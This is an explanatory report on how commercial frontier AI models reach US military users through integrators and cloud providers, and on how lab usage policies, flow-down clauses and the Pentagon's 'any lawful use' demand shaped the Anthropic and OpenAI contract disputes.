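# Who controls model behavior when frontier AI models reach militaries through integrators

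## How does a commercial AI model reach a military user?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The best-known American ones are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their makers sell them mainly to businesses and the public, but US intelligence and defense agencies have also used them since 2024, for work ranging from summarizing reports to planning operations. A military unit often gets such a model inside another company's software, with the model running on a third company's computers. What each company is allowed or able to do with the model depends on how it reached the unit.

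Four parties are usually involved. The lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, trains the model. The cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, owns the data centers that run it. The integrator builds the model into a product or system that it supplies to a government. In the best-documented case, the integrator is Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The end user is the government body or service member who uses the finished system. In the American cases, this is usually some part of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does by training Gemini and owning a large cloud business.

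A model moves along this chain as a set of files. The files contain the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful answers. Running the model requires the weights and enough computing power, and anyone who lacks either can only send requests to someone who runs it.

A running model takes in text and returns text. Whoever deploys it can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's request. A system prompt might tell the model that it is assisting intelligence analysts and should answer only from the attached reports. A refusal occurs when the model declines all or part of a request. For example, a model trained for the general public might refuse to say which of three bridges an air strike should destroy first, or reply only with generalities about logistics. A usage policy, also called an acceptable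 use policy, is the lab's written terms on what customers may and may not do with its model. Because the policy is an agreement between organizations rather than part of the software, a model can keep answering requests that violate it.

Much of this military work takes place on classified networks, which hold secret government information and are open only to people with a security clearance. Many are air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to the public internet. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, and a company needs accreditation at a given level before its systems may hold data of that sensitivity. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified material, Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

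### Claude's path into the Maven Smart System

The public record is fullest for Claude's path into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. That path was in use from late 2024 to 2026, and the Pentagon has since moved Maven to other models, but it still shows how a commercial model can reach a military user.

The process starts with Anthropic, which holds the model weights. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and AWS announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version trained or configured for government work. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models solely for US national security customers and limited access to people who work in classified environments.

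In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Palantir was the prime contractor on Maven, so Anthropic's agreement was with Palantir. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

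Under the 2024 partnership, agencies reached Anthropic's Claude through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running machine-learning models. The deployed weights therefore sat on AWS infrastructure, inside an environment that AWS supported and for which Palantir held Impact Level 6 accreditation. The three companies did not say in their announcement whose staff administered the weights or what terms governed their dealings with one another. AWS has been more explicit about Bedrock, another of its services for supplying models. It explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs each lab's models in a dedicated account that the lab cannot enter. This describes Bedrock in general and does not settle how Palantir's classified environment worked, but it is consistent with the court's description of a lab that hands over a model for others to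 run.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that, after the handover, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and their own evaluations before a new Claude model went into use. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither carried out nor supervised this testing, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

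Accreditation is a large part of why commercial models reach the military through integrators. Palantir and AWS were among a small number of companies with Level 6 accreditation when they brought Claude in. Claude did not receive its own authorization for Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified work, until June 2025, about seven months later. Michael said in 2026 that integrating a model into classified systems "is not just putting your software on a public cloud", and that the Pentagon could not easily turn on a few other models.

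The next step was Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes AIP as the layer through which Maven uses large language models. Palantir supplies both this software and, through its partnerships with labs, the underlying language model. Commercial AIP customers can choose from a catalog of models, but the choice was far narrower on classified networks because Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models there. Claude powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon replaced it.

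Project Maven is older than any of these models. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner soon after. The resulting Maven Smart System gathers intelligence from many sources onto one shared map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user can select a possible target on the map, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the system "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. With software as a service, the supplier typically maintains the software and the customer pays for access.

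The contract for this last step is between Palantir and the Pentagon. Its ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon added the Maven Smart System work to the contract that fall.

The analyst at the end of the chain sees a map, some menus and a text box. Separate computer-vision models spot vehicles in drone footage and draw yellow boxes around them. The language model works mainly with text, and former Maven official Sean Batir has said it helps interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir's documentation lists one tool for working with documents that users upload, another that provides assistants that use an organization's own information, and a third for building new functions on a language model without writing code.

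For example, the analyst might ask which units have moved toward a certain port in the past week. AIP would combine the question with the system prompt and the relevant reports, then send everything to the model. The model's answer would return through AIP to the analyst, who evaluates it. If military staff use these tools to build their own assistants, they will write some of the standing instructions and Palantir will write others. The analyst signs no agreement with Anthropic or AWS, so how far Anthropic's terms reach the analyst depends on what the contracts in between pass along.

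Stanley (2026) reported in his *Written Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee that Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026. His figure is safer than CSIS's earlier estimate of close to 80,000, which was extrapolated from an older count and Palantir's claim that its user base doubled every six months. Stanley also credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran. That total covers the whole system, and the language model's share is unknown. The closest thing to an estimate comes from an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who thought that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

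### Other routes

A lab can also contract with the Pentagon directly. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made separate agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). For such work, the office often uses other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the ordinary procurement rules. Stanley told Congress that the office had cut the time needed to award one from years to as little as 45 days.

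A lab can contract directly with a military, without an integrator, but the contract does not by itself put a model on a network. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the company's July 2025 agreement as a commitment to work out possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype. By then, contractors had already brought Claude onto classified systems. Anthropic was therefore both a direct contractor to the Pentagon for the prototype work and a supplier to Palantir of the model that analysts were actually using. Who holds the weights under a direct agreement depends on where the model runs, and the lab may still need a cloud provider with the right accreditation.

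Microsoft has long sold access to OpenAI's models through the catalog of Azure, its cloud, and it runs them in its own data centers. An agency that buys this way contracts with Microsoft or one of its resellers, and the agency's own programmers, or a contractor's, build the application that uses the model. The cloud provider hosts the weights and sells their use, and the lab doesn't have to deal with the agency. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, federal users can now also get OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through Amazon Bedrock and AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work.

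Palantir delivers Claude in more than one way. Under its FedStart program, which Anthropic joined in April 2025, Palantir offered agencies Anthropic's own Claude application on Google's cloud at Impact Level 5. Palantir provided a compliant environment for running that application, whereas for Maven it had built the product around the model.

Most Pentagon staff who use a commercial model do so through GenAI.mil, a website the department opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. It first offered a special version of Gemini cleared for Level 5. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), an article from the Pentagon's own news service. The Pentagon runs the portal and the labs supply the assistants, so no integrator like Palantir turns the model into a targeting or planning product.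 Users mostly chat, upload files and set up simple custom assistants. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other software could not call its models automatically. Maven's language features depend on that kind of connection.

Open-weight models change the chain more than any of these. The lab publishes the weights for download, usually under a license, and anyone who accepts the license can then run a copy. In November 2024 Meta made its Llama models available to US defense partners, and Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had trained further for national security work and offered through its own government platform. The integrator here holds the weights, chooses the computers, writes the system prompt and can retrain the model. The lab may never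 learn that a particular copy exists, and its remaining tie to the user is the license.

### Routes and models in late 2026

Maven remained the most important classified route. In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it now belongs to the Super Intelligence Office. This is the former Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, renamed after the Trump administration ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Maven still has the same integrator but uses different models. Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude months earlier, along with about 90 percent of the Pentagon's total classified use, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. Maven's users were by then working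 with ChatGPT and Grok. He said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he was defending the switch, and these claims did not come from a published test.

The Pentagon has also widened the set of companies it deals with directly on classified networks. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements for Levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, so SpaceX is on the list partly as a lab. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle are there chiefly for their data centers. Michael described open-source models as a new effort for the department, alongside the proprietary ones. DefenseScoop could not establish at the time whether all eight companies were already authorized to operate on the classified networks,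 so some of them may not have had models running there.

On the unclassified side, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million, according to Pentagon figures reported by Fortune (2026). Users could choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026, with accreditation for classified networks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The Pentagon plans to take over some of the cloud provider's work itself. Stanley's testimony described a program called the AI Arsenal, with large computing centers on federal land for training models on classified data, regional centers for adapting them to local needs, and portable "data centers in a box" that could run models on ships or trucks with no outside connection.

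## What do usage policies and contracts forbid, and whom do they bind?

A usage policy binds the people and organizations that have agreed to it, and Maven's analysts had not agreed to Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy for the general public would have forbidden much of their work, but the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a much looser version. Whether the rules allowed a particular use therefore depends on which version was in the contract and who had signed it.

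### Anthropic's policy and its exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's software. It forbids designing, producing or testing weapons, mounting them on drones, and building or running weapons software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids tracking people without their consent, and its examples include battlefield management, facial recognition and predictive policing. Users may not break into networks without the owner's permission, pick out content for a government to censor, or run influence campaigns through fake accounts. An analyst bound by these terms who used Claude to rank targets for an air strike would break at least two of the rules.

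The current edition of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated summary by ConductAtlas. Its wording is therefore newer than most of the events in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The policy allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, as long as Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. An earlier edition of the *Usage Policy* already had this clause. The clause does not require Anthropic to publish what it agrees to, so the public policy is a poor guide to what a particular agency may do.

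Anthropic published one set of exceptions to its usage policy in June 2024, when two Claude 3 models became available through Amazon's cloud services for intelligence agencies and other government customers. The exceptions, described in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to how dangerous a model could be.

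By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted considerably more. According to the undisputed facts in an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the companies whose platforms delivered Claude to the Pentagon had accepted a policy that permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The Pentagon's version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

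The court did not reproduce the policy or define those two terms, and other restrictions may have applied. When the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept these two, which suggests the policy then in force contained more than two.

| Activity | Public policy (2026 wording) | Exceptions for selected agencies (June 2024) | Pentagon platform partners (by January 2026) |
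|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | No general permission; tracking people without consent forbidden | Allowed where legally authorized | Allowed, along with certain intelligence collection |
| Cyber operations | Forbidden without the network owner's authorization | "Malicious" operations forbidden | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design, testing, targeting and fire control forbidden | Design and use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden; other limits not public |
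| Surveillance of Americans | Tracking people without consent forbidden | General restrictions still applied | Mass surveillance forbidden; other limits not public |

The clearest change is in cyber operations, although the court's account does not show when Anthropic made it. The change on weapons is harder to measure because a ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not specify how much Claude may help a human who chooses the target. In a March 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon's Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in warfighting systems. He called that use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor. The Pentagon was thus relying on a contract between two other parties to justify its use of Claude.

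### How a rule travels from the lab to the military

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. Anthropic can state in its policy that the rules apply to the end users of any product containing Claude, but that alone does not bind someone who never agreed to the policy.

When Anthropic puts its ban on mass surveillance of Americans into its agreement with Palantir, the ban binds Palantir but not the Pentagon, which is not a party to that agreement. For the ban to reach the Pentagon, Palantir has to put a matching term into its own contract with the department. A term in the Anthropic agreement that obliges Palantir to do this is called a flow-down clause. The Pentagon must then hold its own staff to the ban through orders and internal rules.

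Such clauses also exist outside defense. DataRobot sells AI software to businesses, and its *AI Policy* (2026) binds users to each model maker's terms as though they had bought the model directly. The policy covers both paying customers and people on free trials, and DataRobot may revise it when the restrictions on other companies' products change.

How much a lab can demand of an integrator depends on the contract's wording. In its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required each customer to follow the usage policy and to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own customers follow it too. An integrator that wrote the policy into its contracts and seriously tried to enforce it would have met the second requirement even if a user broke the policy. Anthropic's current standard contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, is stricter. It allows the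 customer "and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with the policy, and it makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. A user's violation therefore counts against the integrator, even if the integrator had no practical way to prevent it.

Anthropic and Palantir have not published the agreement that covered Maven. The court's ruling shows that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted Anthropic's policy, but not whether their own contracts bound the Pentagon to the same limits.

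Palantir's general terms give some idea of how the next link works. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), which it filed in a British government purchasing catalogue, require customers to follow a list of use case restrictions and a separate addendum for AIP. Customers are responsible for monitoring their users' accounts and for any breach by those users. Palantir's *License and Services Agreement*, which a reseller offers to American government buyers, counts third-party software and models as part of the licensed software, so Palantir's license terms can also cover a lab's model.

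Customers have some choice about which labs' terms they accept. Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the customer's administrators manage which model families are available. Once administrators enable a supplier, Palantir may add more of that supplier's models if the terms they accepted allow it.

For a lab, the most important provision in Palantir's general terms is that Palantir and its customer agree there are "no third party beneficiaries". A third-party beneficiary is an outsider who can enforce a contract because the parties intended their promises to benefit that outsider. Without that status, a lab could not sue the customer under Palantir's contract, even if the contract repeated the lab's policy word for word, because only Palantir could enforce it against the customer. However, a negotiated order form overrides these general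 terms, and the Maven contract may be different.

Contracts also bind the companies that host models for integrators. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* says that Palantir obtains technical and contractual guarantees from outside hosts before offering the models they host. The hosts may not keep customers' prompts or train on them, and their staff may not see them. These guarantees protect customers' data, but they also leave the model's supplier with little direct evidence of what users are doing.

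A lab can have a direct contract with an agency that buys through a reseller. The 2025 federal edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is for agencies that order Claude through the reseller Carahsoft. The agency pays through Carahsoft, but the terms are an agreement between the agency and Anthropic, and the agency accepts the usage policy for itself and its users. If the agency broke the policy, Anthropic would therefore have a claim against it, which Anthropic would lack if the agency had dealt only with an integrator.

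Cloud providers add their own rules. Under the same federal terms, an agency that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI must comply with the cloud provider's policies and agreements as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic takes no responsibility for those platforms and gets no access to the agency's data on them. Microsoft also has a code of conduct for customers of its AI services.

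### What a lab can do about a breach

If Anthropic learned that a military unit had used Claude for mass surveillance through an integrator's product, its policy would allow it to warn the user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. But if Anthropic had no contract with the unit, its legal claim would be against the integrator. During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) that his company was "legitimately still in the middle of all this" and that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs."

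Anthropic's standard business terms would put the lab in a fairly strong position. It can ask the customer for information about how it uses Claude, and it can suspend some or all of the service as soon as it reasonably believes the customer or one of its users is violating the policy. It can end the contract for a serious breach if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of being notified. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

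Financial remedies would matter less. The customer has to defend Anthropic if a third party sues over a use that violated the policy. For most other claims, the terms exclude lost profits and cap liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Since the people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, Anthropic might struggle to prove that it lost much itself.

Suspending an integrator could also cut off users who had done nothing wrong. On the Pentagon's systems, suspension would require someone else's cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing.

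The integrator has remedies against its customer. Palantir may suspend a customer when it reasonably suspects a violation of its acceptable use rules, if it gives notice by the time the suspension begins. Either party may end the agreement if the other leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days. But in the surveillance example, Palantir would have to act against its customer to protect another company's rule, and it would risk the larger contract.

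Government contracts weaken these remedies further. Much like the commercial terms, Anthropic's federal terms let it suspend or terminate service immediately after a breach by the agency or any user. But it can do so only as the law permits, including the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims between federal agencies and their contractors. Anthropic must bring any claim of breach under that act, keep performing until the claim is finally resolved, and comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. It can suspend service outside these limits only to address risks to the service itself, such as an attack. Anthropic therefore probably could not cut off an agency quickly if the agency disputed the breach.

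The federal terms also drop the duty to defend Anthropic against lawsuits for agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which restricts the government from promising money that Congress has not provided. If Anthropic updates its usage policy, the new version generally does not apply during an agency's current order unless the agency buys more services. If the agency considers the change material, it and Anthropic must negotiate. Two agencies could therefore use the same model under different versions of the policy.

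Defense contracts commonly require suppliers to keep working during a dispute. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of the Pentagon's AI purchasing, traces this duty to a disputes clause that contracts under the main defense procurement rules must contain. The supplier has to "proceed diligently" even if it believes the government broke the contract first. Commercial contracts seldom require this. A supplier that stopped anyway would probably be in serious breach itself, and the episode would count against it when it bid for later work.

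If Palantir's Maven contract contains that clause, Palantir would still owe the Pentagon a working system even if a lab withdrew its model during a dispute. Palantir would therefore have a strong reason to resist the withdrawal or find another model. The clause is not mandatory in other transaction agreements like those the four labs signed in 2025, so a lab's duties during a dispute depend on its own agreement.

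### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's terms banned use for "military and warfare" until 2024, when the company removed the phrase. By 2026 it was describing three narrower limits. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, spokesperson Nate Evans said that OpenAI's signed agreement with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the bans that Anthropic refused to give up. A spokesperson's summary is not enough to determine how similar they are in practice, because that depends on the contract's definitions and exceptions.

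OpenAI has also described a limit based on who the user is. On March 2, 2026, it announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, pointed out that OpenAI then had a $3.5 million contract for AI training with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The contract is consistent with OpenAI's statement because Cyber Command is a separate organization, but it shows that a limit naming certain agencies can leave closely related ones free to use the model.

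Google's former limit was a promise about its own conduct. It grew out of the dispute over Project Maven, in which more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking management to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". Management refused to cancel the work, and Trope thinks the contract, which is not public, probably gave Google no right to do so. Google later chose not to seek follow-on work. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company was not developing AI for use in weapons but would continue to work with the military in many other areas.

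Google's pledge covered surveillance as well as technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google could reverse it in 2025 without renegotiating anything because customers had never signed it. Any limit on what the Pentagon may do with Gemini has to come from a contract or a usage policy. Neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions about their Pentagon agreements.

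Meta's position is different again because it releases Llama's weights. The acceptable use policy that came with Llama 3 in 2024 ruled out military, warfare and espionage uses, so American defense users needed an exception, which Meta made that November. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report from the same week, described Meta's decision as part of a wider rush by AI companies to win defense customers for strategic and financial reasons. Meta can object to a use that breaks Llama's license, but it has no service to suspend.

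### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's direct agreements with the four labs were separate from the arrangement that brought Claude to Maven. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, said the agreements were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

In 2026, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these agreements and their amendments through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In the agreements, the labs promised to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

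Much of the contracts' text covers an exchange of knowledge. The Pentagon could give the labs datasets for testing models on defense tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on the Pentagon's strategy, report on how their models performed and where the technology was going, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use AI. The contracts' stated aim is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

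The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that this gives companies a say in judging the dangers of their own products. She prefers independent assessments. The labs know their unreleased models better than anyone else, but that is also a reason for the Pentagon to want someone else to check their reports.

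Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought that the close collaboration, and especially the mention of autonomous systems, cast doubt on the limits that the labs claim to have set. The released text supports her on how closely the companies and the military planned to work together. It is weaker evidence about the limits, because "autonomous systems" can include unarmed drones and supply vehicles as well as weapons that select their own targets. The Intercept's account quotes nothing from the original agreements that bans a particular use or permits fully autonomous weapons.

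The agreements may also have been worth less than the headlines implied. The government may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but it does not have to spend it all. Poulson reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement. Such figures are hard to find because other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending website.

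The government heavily redacted many of the released documents. Later versions of the agreements required the labs to deliver additional items, but the government removed the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The release includes only one contract for use on classified networks, an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026. It provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, which direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Two other documents concern how often OpenAI's model should refuse requests, but OpenAI and the Pentagon called them drafts released by mistake.

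The February amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements. OpenAI maintains that its three limits are in the signed contract, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the released pages.

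## What does an "any lawful use" clause change?

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Some contracts say "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes" instead. A lab that accepts the clause can no longer add its own limits or object under the contract to a lawful use, even one that its usage policy would have forbidden. The law still applies, so an analyst who cannot legally read someone's mail cannot legally have a model read it either.

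Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause Pentagon policy in the department's AI strategy, a memorandum dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

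Other orders in the memorandum would make it easier to replace a lab that refused. Program managers had to require documented interfaces, so that another company could connect its product without the prime contractor's help. The Pentagon's AI office had to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and make this a primary criterion in choosing models.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the standard clause since then. On October 20 it issued template contract language for AI purchases, but its purpose is to carry out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buying offices may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

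### How the clause reaches integrators and labs

Hegseth's order covers any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. On its face, that includes a contract with an integrator whose product contains a language model. He did not mention subcontractors or say whether the department had to amend existing contracts. On Maven, the lab supplies Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon, so the clause would bind Palantir first.

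Suppose Palantir promises the Pentagon any lawful use, but its license from a lab forbids mass surveillance of Americans. If a military unit found a lawful way to carry out such surveillance, Palantir's contract with the Pentagon would allow it, but Palantir could be in breach of its license. To avoid that, Palantir would have to persuade the lab to drop the restriction or find another model, so the clause can put pressure on a lab that never signed it.

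The Pentagon made the demand directly to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the new provision would have let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". It would have given contractors, as users of the model, the same freedom as the department, whereas Hegseth's memorandum concerns what the Pentagon's suppliers must agree to.

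The Pentagon may also struggle to learn from an integrator what limits a model has. An attachment to the October guidance, which Harper quotes, acknowledges that the information available depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain. Companies closer to the original developer can generally provide more.

### The negotiations with Anthropic

The dispute over wording began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon made its demand during talks about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued over these two exceptions by email and exchanged draft contract language. The court's account gives each side's position but not the wording of the drafts, so it is unclear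 how either side would have defined "mass" or "autonomous".

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) based his case for the weapons exception mainly on reliability. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defense. But he argued that current models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

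Amodei's case for the surveillance exception was mostly about values and the state of the law. He wrote that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For instance, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people. In the emails, Anthropic also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

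Better models could eventually remove most of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his main objection to surveillance, because a more capable model can assemble more complete profiles. A contract that only postponed both uses until the technology improved would therefore have left the surveillance dispute unresolved.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not set such rules at all. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account the government did not dispute. But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. In his March 2 memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown when it insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

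Michael also said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. An offer of exceptions made the ban less rigid, but a commander who needed one during an operation would have had to wait for a company's permission. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions apart from its usage policy. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

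To Amodei's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon objected to the principle as well as the practical effect, so its objection would stand even if he was right. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael's later view that the military's rules and policies cannot be left to a single company. On the other side, the commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language and thought Anthropic would have been happy to continue under its existing terms.

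Anthropic did not agree by Hegseth's deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Drafting nevertheless continued for a few days. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In September, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that a legal challenge to the designation had failed.

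### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, lists the company's three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract excerpts OpenAI published are more qualified than this list.

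The published language first gives the Pentagon the permission it had asked Anthropic for. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Later passages limit particular uses, mostly by referring to existing rules.

The contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites in its January 25, 2023 version. That directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic environments, which the Pentagon would have had to meet anyway.

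The passage on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a human's approval under the same authorities. If no rule required a person to approve a type of score or ranking, the passage would not stop the Pentagon from automating it, although OpenAI's public red line suggests that it would.

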